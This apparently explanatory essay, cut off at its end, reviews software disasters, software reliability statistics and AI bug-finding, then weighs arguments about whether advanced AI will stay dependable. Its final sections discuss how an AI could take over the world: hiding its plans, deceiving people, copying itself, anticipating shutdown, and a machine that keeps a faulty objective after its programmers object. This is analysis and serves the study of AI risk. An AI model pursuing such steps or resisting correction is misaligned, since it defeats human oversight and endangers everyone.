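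During alignment, the program converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. The number stayed well below that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large, the conversion failed and the standby unit shut down. The active unit failed in the same way about a twentieth of a second later and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, began to break up and destroyed itself, as its designers intended in such an emergency.

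The programmers had checked the conversions for numbers that could be too large, found seven variables at risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its maximum workload. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was true of the speed variable on Ariane 4. Several of the project's partners agreed to this decision and to leaving Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

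The shutdown therefore followed the specification, which required the unit to stop its processor after any error of this kind. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". In Boehm's terms, the unit could pass verification and still fail validation, because engineers checked it against documents that did not describe the rocket it would fly on. For the same reason, no one tested it with the new trajectory. The Board found that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem.

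The rule about shutting down was meant for components that wear out or break at random, where switching to a spare is a good plan. It doesn't work for a design error, because two copies of the same program will fail on the same input. The Board thought the units should have kept sending their best estimate of the rocket's position and movement. It recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods showed it to be correct, whereas the project had assumed the reverse.

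Whether it is wise to stop depends on what the software controls. Stopping is the cautious choice for a radiation machine, but it is about the worst thing a guidance system can do while a rocket is in flight. The specification contained a fixed rule for stopping, and the unit had no way to detect that the rule no longer made sense.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroking firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its computers bought and sold shares that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The losses nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas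 LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, filled a customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. An old function in it, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to another part of the program. After that, Power Peg could not stop when an order was full, but the programmers did not retest it.

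In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders properly, but on the eighth the flag switched Power Peg back on.

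That server received 212 customer orders and kept sending smaller orders for each one long after it had been filled. In 45 minutes it made about 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars in 154 stocks. Another part of its system registered that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had set these messages up as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The unwanted shares then piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but going over the limit did not stop any orders. When staff noticed the problem, they guessed that the new code was the cause and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began running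 Power Peg too.

The router clearly did not do what Knight wanted, since it should have stopped when each order was full. But the coding mistake that disabled the counter had caused no harm for seven years, and it led to disaster only because Knight also missed a server, reused a flag and had no automatic limits. The SEC mostly emphasized these management failures. It pointed out that a similar mistake in October 2011, when one of Knight's trading desks used test data in live trading, had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight had guarded against that particular mistake but had not looked more widely at how to stop erroneous orders.

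Speed mattered more in this case than in the others. A clerk who accidentally filled an order twice would cost the firm a little money, and someone would probably notice before he repeated the mistake a thousand times. The SEC's order says that fast automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. A flight-control function called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the Lion Air plane's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was pointing too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

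MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls. When the measured angle was too large, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. The plane had two angle sensors, but MCAS relied on only one of them, according to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. On the Lion Air plane, the left and right sensor readings differed by about 21 degrees before it left the runway.

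KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the flight second by second. Just after take-off, a stall warning began to shake the captain's controls, and several other warnings appeared. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS started moving the tail. The captain used a switch on his control column to bring the nose back up, and about five seconds after he released it, MCAS usually pushed the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times in the last six and a half minutes of the flight. For most of that time, the captain kept the tail close to a safe position while the first officer read from a checklist for unreliable airspeed readings. The crew never completed the checklist.

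The captain then asked the first officer to take over. MCAS ran for eight seconds, and the first officer corrected nose-up for one second. His later corrections were also too short. Within a minute the plane was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute, although he was pulling on the control column with up to 103 pounds of force.

The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. A pilot riding in the cockpit as a passenger remarked that the plane was diving, and the captain switched off the electric motor that moved the tail. When he switched it on again, the nose dropped, so he turned it back off and flew the rest of the way to Jakarta by hand. His report did not mention the tail movements or the switch that had stopped them, so neither the maintenance engineer nor the next crew learned about them. The engineer might still have found the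 bad sensor if the cockpit had displayed a message that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to have this message, but a subcontractor's software showed it only on planes with an optional gauge, which Lion Air had not chosen. Neither Boeing nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noticed this before the plane entered service. Boeing later decided that it wasn't a safety problem and put off the correction until the next software update.

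The missing message departed from the plane's specification. Whether MCAS itself followed its specification is less clear. It was built to lower the nose when a sensor reading was too high, and it did so. However, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, says that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. It also says that both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the plane's certification had complied with the rules. The committee argues that if they were right, the rules were at fault.

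Both investigations faulted the assumptions behind the design. The Indonesian report concluded that the design and certification of MCAS "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control", as quoted in the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). The House committee blamed mistaken assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, along with production pressure, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers and weak FAA oversight. Boeing had counted on pilots to correct an unwanted movement of the tail. The two Lion Air crews had no training on MCAS. Both faced a stall warning and conflicting speed readings, and the second crew also received a stream of instructions from air traffic control.

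MCAS also had a great deal of authority over the tail. Any one of its movements was fairly easy to undo, and the captain undid most of them. But MCAS could keep repeating them, and each new movement started from wherever the pilots had left the tail. A pilot who corrected too little each time would leave the tail further out of position after every cycle.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight made a judgement that the software could not. In a more famous example from the Cold War, a new Soviet satellite system reported just after midnight on 26 September 1983 that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon afterwards reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. He told them it was a false alarm.

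In interviews years later, Petrov said that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He also didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed any launch. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellites detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the system misidentified as the glow of rocket engines.

The software had measured brightness. Petrov used judgement, asking himself what the Americans could hope to gain from such a small attack. The story needs some caution, because much of it rests on his own account, he said he had been far from certain, and he had no power to launch anything himself. People were also present in the other cases, with mixed results. The operator at Tyler pressed the key to proceed, and Knight's engineers removed the code that was working. A person is a useful check on a program only if they have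 the right information and enough time to use it.

### Would more capable programs have done better?

| Case | Did the program follow its specification? | Where was the main fault? | Did speed, authority or automation enlarge the harm? | Would a more capable program have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | No, though little written specification seems to have existed | Code, and a company that trusted it too much | Yes, because software had replaced hardware interlocks | Yes, but so would a simple interlock |
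| Ariane 5 | Yes, in shutting down | An assumption left over from Ariane 4 | Yes, because nobody could have intervened in time | Perhaps, if it could recognise impossible flight data |
| Knight Capital | No, since it kept trading after orders were full | Organisation, with an old coding error | Yes, greatly | Only if it checked its own output; a faster one would have lost more |
| 737 MAX | Disputed | Assumptions about sensors and pilots, and organisation | Yes, because MCAS could move the tail again and again | Probably, if it compared both sensors |
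| 1983 false alarm | Unclear | An assumption about what satellites would see | It left little time, but a person stood in between | Probably, if it could tell sunlight from rocket exhaust |

The last column depends on what the program would have been better at. A more capable version of Knight's router, by the measure Knight cared about, would have sent orders faster and so lost money faster, as in the example of the sluice gate with its goal reversed, where a better search procedure found a worse flood. A program that was better at noticing its own mistakes would have helped in every case. But the necessary checks were simple, such as comparing two sensors, or comparing the number of shares ordered with the number traded, and computers of the time could have run them. They were missing because the people responsible had not seen the need for them or had decided to do without them.

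Better programmers would have prevented some of the harm. The errors in the Therac-25 were elementary, and a careful reviewer, human or otherwise, might well have found them. But Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual in this respect. They say that in most accidents involving computers, the code meets its requirements, but the requirements omit something or mishandle some condition in the outside world. Ariane 5 fits that description well, and the 737 MAX fits it in part. More skilful coding would not have prevented the loss of Ariane 5, because the engineers had considered the risky conversion and agreed to leave it unprotected.

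Some of the engineers' remedies did not depend on the program being correct. The circuit added to the Therac-25 measured the beam and cut it off, and it would work equally well against bugs that nobody had found. Such a safeguard is not much use unless it is independent of the software, and engineers do not always keep it independent. Looking back after 30 years, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where hardware backups survive, software often controls them.

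These cases give only weak support to the idea that capability does not produce wisdom. They show that a program can do a demanding job well and still behave absurdly when conditions change, but a chess computer is enough to show that. None of the programs had any understanding to misuse. The Therac-25's software contained no information about what a patient was, and Knight's router contained none about the firm's interest in staying in business. In the terms used for the agent with the complaints backlog, they could not have misunderstood an instruction or ignored one that they understood. Someone who believes that judgement comes with general intelligence can accept every finding in these reports and say that the programs were too stupid, although most of the poor judgement in the reports was by people, who had plenty of general intelligence.

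The reports are also a selection of failures, so they don't show how common such failures are. The Therac-25 at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident there. Boeing's records, which KNKT consulted, list 27 occasions between 2001 and 2018 when a 737's stall warning went off during or shortly after take-off. The crew turned back in 18 cases, diverted to another airport in three and continued to their destination in five. The outcome of the remaining case is unknown.

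## Whether software became more dependable as it became more capable

Accident reports cannot show whether software has become more dependable, because that requires knowing the failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of uses. If an old program fails ten times in a thousand uses and its successor fails a hundred times in a million, the successor causes ten times as many failures even though its failure rate is a hundred times lower.

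When the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum looked back on a decade of failed computer projects, its editors admitted that nobody had a comprehensive database and said they had "handpicked" the most interesting cases, according to Slashdot's *Lessons From a Decade of IT Failures*. That is a sensible way to find lessons, but it cannot show a trend, because there would be enough interesting failures to fill a magazine whether failures were becoming rarer or more common.

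Counting defects can mislead too. Suppose programmers used to leave ten defects in every thousand lines of code and now leave one. An old program of 100,000 lines would contain 1,000 defects, and a modern one of 10 million lines would contain 10,000, despite its lower defect rate. Whether the modern program fails more often depends on how often its users run into those defects.

Dependability is also narrower than wisdom. A dependable program rarely fails at its job, but it may be unable to detect when the job no longer makes sense. Still, the long record of software dependability gives some idea of what improves as software becomes more capable and why.

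### Hoare's question

The defect rates in that example come from Tony Hoare, a computer scientist who pioneered mathematical proofs about programs. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) recalled that twenty years earlier, it was reasonable to expect such errors to severely limit the size of programs. Instead, telephone exchanges came to run on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year, and telephone service became much more reliable. Hoare also cited an analysis of several thousand deaths involving dependence on computers, in which software errors explained only about ten, mostly in radiation treatment for cancer. Computers still played some part in the other deaths, so the analysis is more reassuring about coding errors than about the use of computers in general.

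Formal proof had contributed little directly, so Hoare looked to ordinary engineering to explain why software had become reliable. Managers made designers defend their decisions to reviewers before anyone wrote code. Testers looked for flaws in a team's working methods as well as in its programs. Programmers also over-engineered, as a civil engineer makes a beam stronger than necessary. They checked for conditions they believed impossible, and they wrote auditing programs that reset suspicious records to safe values. In one system, such audits had lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. The audits occasionally lost data, which telephone callers did not notice but air traffic controllers would. Hoare gave research on proofs some indirect credit because it had led to programming languages that made mistakes easier to avoid.

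Hoare was puzzled that removing individual bugs made programs noticeably better, when swatting individual mosquitoes does nothing to control a swarm. He guessed that there are two kinds of bugs, one that causes failures immediately and a much more numerous kind that hardly ever causes any. People use even a general-purpose program in a few common ways, so tests and early customers soon find the first kind.

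He estimated that in a mature system, the circumstances that trigger a typical newly discovered error might not recur for 5,000 years. If a hundred such errors appear each year, the system must contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 errors. Correcting each one as it appeared would take a thousand years to reduce the error rate by a fifth. A program can therefore be very dependable and still contain a huge number of defects.

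Hoare called this a conjecture and wanted researchers to test it. The conjecture also assumes that people keep using the program in the same ways. He noted that errors often rose sharply again when a supplier delivered a new version, and Ariane 5 failed when its engineers reused old software on a new trajectory. Cook (2018) returned to Hoare's question in *Software quality*. By then, programs had become far larger and formal proof had still not caught on.

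### Four generations of airliner

Aviation is unusual because it has good counts of both accidents and flights. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built passenger and cargo jets into four generations by their technology and gives the number of fatal accidents per million flights for each, averaged over ten years.

| Generation | Typical technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
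|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Dials, early automatic flight systems | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | 0.04 | 2025 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces electronically. Flight envelope protection is software that keeps the plane within safe limits of speed and angle.

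The figures for the two older generations come from earlier periods, when airports, training and regulation were also different. Comparing generations 3 and 4 is fairer because both flew in the same decade. Generation 4's accident rate was less than a third of generation 3's, though some of that difference may come from the airlines, the routes and the age of the aircraft.

Airbus also has an interest in the result, since its own planes made 79% of the generation 4 flights in 2025. It places the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, although that plane entered service only in 2017. But the two MAX crashes are too few to account for the gap, because generation 3 planes make about 14 million flights a year and their accident rate implies roughly 20 fatal accidents in a decade. Airbus left out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established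 the cause. Including that crash would not close the gap.

The types of accident that became rarer are more persuasive evidence that the software helped. Between generations 2 and 3, when terrain warnings arrived, the rate of fatal accidents in which crews flew a controllable plane into the ground fell by 87%. Between generations 3 and 4, accidents in which planes ran off the runway fell by 60%, while accidents from loss of control, which envelope protection is meant to prevent, fell by 91%. Airbus' *Accident Rates* records no fatal loss-of-control accidents for generation 4 in the last decade. Better training or regulation would not obviously have helped the planes with this protection so much more than the others.

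More capable software therefore probably made flying safer. But engineers designed these functions to prevent particular kinds of accident they had learned about from earlier crashes. Airbus also credits regulation, training and a culture of reporting problems. The MAX's MCAS was an extra automatic function too, but Boeing added it to make a new plane handle like an old one.

### Projects that still fail

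Software projects have a less encouraging record. World spending on information technology rose from $1.7 trillion in 2005 to $5.6 trillion, after adjusting for inflation. Yet in *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing* (2025), the risk analyst Robert Charette found no marked improvement in success rates (quoted in Nielsen, 2025, *How IT Managers Fail Software Projects*). *Comparative Research on IT Project Failure Rates* (Arcidiacono, 2026) likewise found failure rates largely unchanged despite better tools.

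Arcidiacono relies partly on figures from the Standish Group, a research firm whose numbers have long been controversial. An article in Communications of the ACM complained that most papers announcing a "software crisis" cited the same Standish study, which reported failure rates of 70% or more. *A replicated survey of IT software project failures* (2008) used surveys of IT departments around the world from 2005 and 2007. It concluded that most projects delivered and that talk of a crisis was perhaps exaggerated, although the failure rate was still arguably high.

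Project failure is also different from undependable software, since a project can finish years late and still produce an excellent program. Better tools may also lead people to attempt harder projects, which would keep the failure rate steady even as programmers improved. Hoare thought most cancelled projects began to go wrong while people were still working out what the customer needed. If so, better programming tools do not address the main cause of cancellation.

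Charette also estimates that failures of software in use cost the United States $1.81 trillion in 2022, more than twice the country's defence budget. This doesn't show that software is becoming less dependable, because the total would grow as businesses did more of their work on computers, even if each program failed less often.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One possible protection against defects in large programs is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and take a majority vote. Engineers call this N-version programming. Suppose each of three versions fails on 700 inputs in a million. If their failures are independent, a given pair will fail together with probability 0.0007 × 0.0007, or about 0.5 in a million. There are three pairs, so the majority would fail on about 1.5 inputs in a million.

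John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, in an experiment published in full in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson had corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed. The students did not agree on a common method and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment.

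Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared its 241 outputs per test with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that the million tests were equivalent to about twenty years of use, because each test represented an unusual event that the radar might detect only once every ten minutes.

The programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst got more than 99% of the tests right. To work out how often versions should have failed together by chance, Knight and Leveson first multiplied the versions' individual chances of success to get P₀, the probability that none fails on a given test. They then calculated P₁, the probability that exactly one fails. The probability that two or more fail is

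P(two or more) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

At the observed failure rates, this comes to about 126 tests in a million. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight versions failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

The students' skill made their programs individually reliable, but the programs still shared faults, which had more to do with the problem than with the students' background. Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. The student with the most experience of such systems, who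 had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and the experiment covered one problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may help much less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed what they did. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. For example, a single copy of a program that fails on average once in a billion hours would have to run for about 114,000 years before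 testers could expect to see one failure.

Cost also limited the use of N-version programming, because writing three versions of a program cost about three times as much as writing one. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with the method again. The extra versions will improve reliability only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

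### One update on millions of computers

Most organisations run identical copies of the same program. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. The update required Falcon to check a 21st piece of information, but another part of the program supplied only 20. On Windows computers, Falcon then tried to read memory beyond the data it had been given, which crashed the whole machine.

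Microsoft estimated that a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems they relied on. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand.

CrowdStrike's faulty update is one entry in a list of disasters and a tiny fraction of all the updates the company had sent. Neither figure measures the damage, which came from sending the same mistake everywhere at once. A single correction can repair all identical copies of a program, but the correction for this update could not reach computers that would no longer start. CrowdStrike had not tried the update on a small group of customers first. Doing so would have limited the harm even if the code had been no better.

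### AI and the hidden bugs

AI models are now finding many of the gentle bugs that Hoare expected to stay hidden. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test by the AI company Anthropic with 21 bugs that others had already found and fixed. Each model received the unfixed code and had to supply an input that made the code behave differently from the fixed version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and the much newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models may have seen some of these bugs in their training data. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, the scores were zero, one and five, so memory alone does not explain the improvement.

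In the same experiments, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs from the code alone, but 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the program was supposed to obey, so part of the difficulty was working out what the program was meant to do.

AI has also greatly reduced the expert work that formal proof requires. Testers often use fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, but they can never try every possible input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 widely shared code libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Such work had previously taken experts years. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and wrote the proofs,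 and a separate program called Rocq checked them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had explained that a model's tendency to make things up matters little here because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way and fixed some of them. One appeared only when an image decoder received about 64 megabytes of data and had more than two gigabytes of memory available, so ordinary tests were unlikely to trigger it.

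The proofs show only that the program will not crash or misuse memory under certain conditions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 points of entry into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a simplified model of one kind of computer. Excel turned gene names into dates without crashing or misusing memory, so a proof of this kind would not have caught that error. In Boehm's terms, AI has made verification much easier, but somebody still has to validate the specification.

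Attackers can search for hidden bugs too. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let outsiders take control of a web server. One flaw arose when PHP ran out of memory while assembling a piece of data. Its clean-up routine could then treat the unfinished data as complete.

The flaws were decades old, but exploiting them took a chain of steps close to the limit of what human researchers could manage, according to researchers at the security company Wiz in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). AI models made this much easier, but a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* says that a person chose where to look, starting from a similar bug found in 2004. Attackers made millions of attempts, but three weeks later only a handful of break-ins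 had been confirmed, and some experts thought the alarm was overblown.

The PHP flaws show a weakness in Hoare's explanation. A bug that users would meet once in 5,000 years does little harm only while nobody is looking for it. An attacker can create the unlikely conditions that trigger it, and AI makes more of those conditions worth trying. Code that had seemed dependable for decades can then become dangerous even if it hasn't changed.

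### Feedback, money and capability

Software seems to become more dependable through feedback, testing and spending, and not through capability alone. The record supports this, with some qualifications.

Spending alone doesn't explain dependability well. If Charette's figures are right, the world tripled its spending on information technology without making projects much more successful. Money matters more when it pays for particular work. PHP's maintainers had known about the memory problem since 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, but did not at first think it urgent. The foundation behind PHP had one full-time employee and 14 contractors. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months, as Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports, but once the danger was clear, the foundation's money let several people work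 on it around the clock.

Feedback explains more, provided that failures are visible and reach someone who can act on them. A plane crash meets both conditions because it is widely reported, investigators look for the cause, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. Hoare observed that error rates fall dramatically when the people who make the errors have to bear the consequences. PHP met neither condition well. The flaws had caused no visible harm, and about 73% of installations used versions too old to receive official corrections. Feedback from ordinary use also cannot reveal a bug that has never affected anyone.

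Extra capability can make software more dependable when people direct it at preventing failures. Envelope protection, which keeps a plane within safe flight limits, needed computers that could fly a plane, and the hardest bugs in Anthropic's test needed the strongest models. But someone still has to act on what the tools find. Anthropic's Mythos models identified 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). By May 2026, the main delay had shifted from finding flaws to getting them fixed, often by maintainers who had little time.

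## Arguments from the software record to advanced AI

Telephone exchanges and airliners became much more dependable as their software grew more capable, and some people infer that very advanced AI will do the same. Others doubt this, citing Ariane 5 and similar disasters. The two sides mostly agree about what happened to software, but not about whether an AI system more capable than its makers would continue the trend.

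### Kruel's extrapolation

Alexander Kruel, a blogger who wrote as XiXiDu, made the optimistic argument in online debates in 2013. He said that software of the time was better than older software at understanding what people mean and at doing it, and that later generations would be better still. But in the usual story about dangerous AI, software eventually understands people superhumanly well yet is catastrophically worse than any earlier program at doing what they mean. Kruel asked his opponents when and why the trend would reverse.

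The trend he described is real. Early route planners needed an exact address, while later ones could find a café from a misspelt name. People prefer software like that, so companies have a strong reason to make it.

Kruel also thought the imagined failure was oddly selective. He said that an ordinary program that goes wrong usually crashes, freezes or halts, and that a self-driving car that cannot cope stops or hits something. The imagined superintelligence would fail only in its purpose and do everything else superbly, including deceiving people.

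The accident record does not really support this contrast. A fault stops a program only if it damages something the program needs to run. Ariane 5's guidance units did shut down, but Knight Capital's router kept trading at full speed, and Excel does not crash when it converts a gene name into a date. One of Kruel's critics gave the example of a spreadsheet whose arithmetic is slightly wrong in the last digits, which will still run for years.

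"Doing what people mean" also combines two things. A program has to work out what someone means, and its developers have to make it act on the answer. The two have improved together in commercial software because developers worked on both and customers complained when either was missing. The trend is therefore good evidence that developers can usually make a program act on what it understands when they can see their failures and try again, but poor evidence that understanding alone will make it do so.

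Kruel still thought AI would very likely lead to catastrophes of some kind, for instance in the hands of hostile people. He also said he would agree with his opponents if a fairly modest program could rewrite itself into something superhuman in a very short time, but he thought such a program was impossible. It would leave no intermediate generations for people to try out and correct, and his trend depends on those generations. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the speed of progress.

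### Loosemore's "dumb superintelligence"

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought the frightening scenarios were incoherent as well as unlikely. In his main example, an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore called this machine a "dumb superintelligence" because it could outwit all of humanity but could not see that "make humans happy" rules out something every human is begging it not to do. He asked why a machine that blundered so badly there would be brilliant at everything else, such as foreseeing an attempt to switch it off.

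Loosemore (2014) developed this argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, claiming that the scenarios depend on a hidden assumption he named the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that follows the doctrine never considers that a conclusion it has reached may be wrong. But a superintelligent machine, he argued, would know that its reasoning is fallible, because its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probability estimates contain errors, and it often has to cut a search short for lack of time. So when its programmers tell it that the drip plan results from a design error, it has every reason to believe them. Loosemore concluded that a machine built on the doctrine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

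He blamed the scenarios on an old picture of AI, in which a machine reasons with explicit logical statements and has one coded goal. He preferred systems in which huge numbers of simple elements settle together on whatever best satisfies many weak constraints. Such a system's motives would be spread out in the same way, so one badly worded goal could not ruin it. He noted that nobody had built a logical machine with anything like human abilities, whereas there were "approximately seven billion" examples of the other kind, namely people.

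Loosemore was largely right about the design, since language models have much more in common with his second kind of system than with his first. But his seven billion examples include people who knowingly do terrible things, so a mind of this kind does not automatically have good aims.

In his central argument, he also treats an objective as if it were a conclusion. "My programmers wanted me to install dopamine drips" is a belief, and a sensible machine would drop it when they protested. But suppose the machine is designed to maximise the amount of dopamine in human brains. It could agree that its programmers had made a mistake, explain the mistake to them, and still have no reason to stop. This is a contradiction only if the machine's objective already refers to what its programmers intended, and giving it such an objective is the difficult part.

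Loosemore did discuss a way of doing so, in which a separate piece of "checking code" could compare the machine's plans with the programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had called something similar an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore replied that if the machine was supposed to check with them before acting, it should not rewire their brains first. This reply is fair, because a rule to ask before acting, unlike an aim of winning approval, forbids rewiring the programmers' brains without asking. Whether developers can reliably build such a rule into a machine cleverer than they are is an engineering question that logic alone does not settle.

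### Fifty steps

Kruel had another argument, based on the number of things that would have to go right. A machine that took over the world would first have to solve a long series of problems, such as obtaining money, hiding its plans and anticipating what people would do to stop it. If its makers were careless enough to get its purpose wrong, it would be surprising if they had got everything else right. Suppose the plan has 50 steps and the machine has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

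0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about half of one per cent.

This is a useful corrective to stories in which every part of a complicated plan works. The weak point is independence, as it was in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A machine's successes could be linked, much as their students' failures were, because one general skill at planning and prediction would help with all 50 steps. Suppose half of all possible machines succeed at 99% of steps and the other half at 81%. The average is still 90%, but the chance that a machine picked at random completes the plan is now

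½ × 0.99⁵⁰ + ½ × 0.81⁵⁰ ≈ ½ × 0.605 + ½ × 0.00003 ≈ 0.30

That is about 60 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the better machines. Retrying matters just as much. If a machine fails 10% of the time but gets a second, independent attempt at each step, it succeeds at 99% of steps and completes the whole plan about 60% of the time.

However, some steps allow no second attempt. If people catch a machine lying or copying itself, they will look for whatever else it has done, perhaps with help from other AI systems. *The bullseye framework*, a sceptic's case against AI doom, argues that a single agent would have to be better than the vast majority of other agents, human and artificial, to gain control of the world. It considers this extremely unlikely because agents gain so much from specialising. The 90% therefore depends on who is resisting and with what tools, as well as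 on the machine. Nobody knows the right figure or the right number of steps.

One can also accept Kruel's premise that capable machines will keep making mistakes and still be alarmed. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* predicts that AI companies will release systems that are impressive and useful but also "screw a lot of things up", and warns that a superintelligence could wipe people out by accident. The 50-step calculation applies to a deliberate takeover, which needs a long run of successes. It doesn't show that such an accident is unlikely, because an accident might need only one large failure.

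The arithmetic also leaves out the faulty objective. Success at the 50 steps means success by the machine's own objective, and a bad objective is not an error by that standard. It need not make the machine any worse at the steps. Kruel counted it as one more thing the machine gets wrong, and asked why the machine would get only that wrong. Careless makers might well introduce both kinds of fault, as he supposed, but they are likely to find and repair faults in capability much sooner than faults in the objective.

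### Why testing may miss a faulty objective

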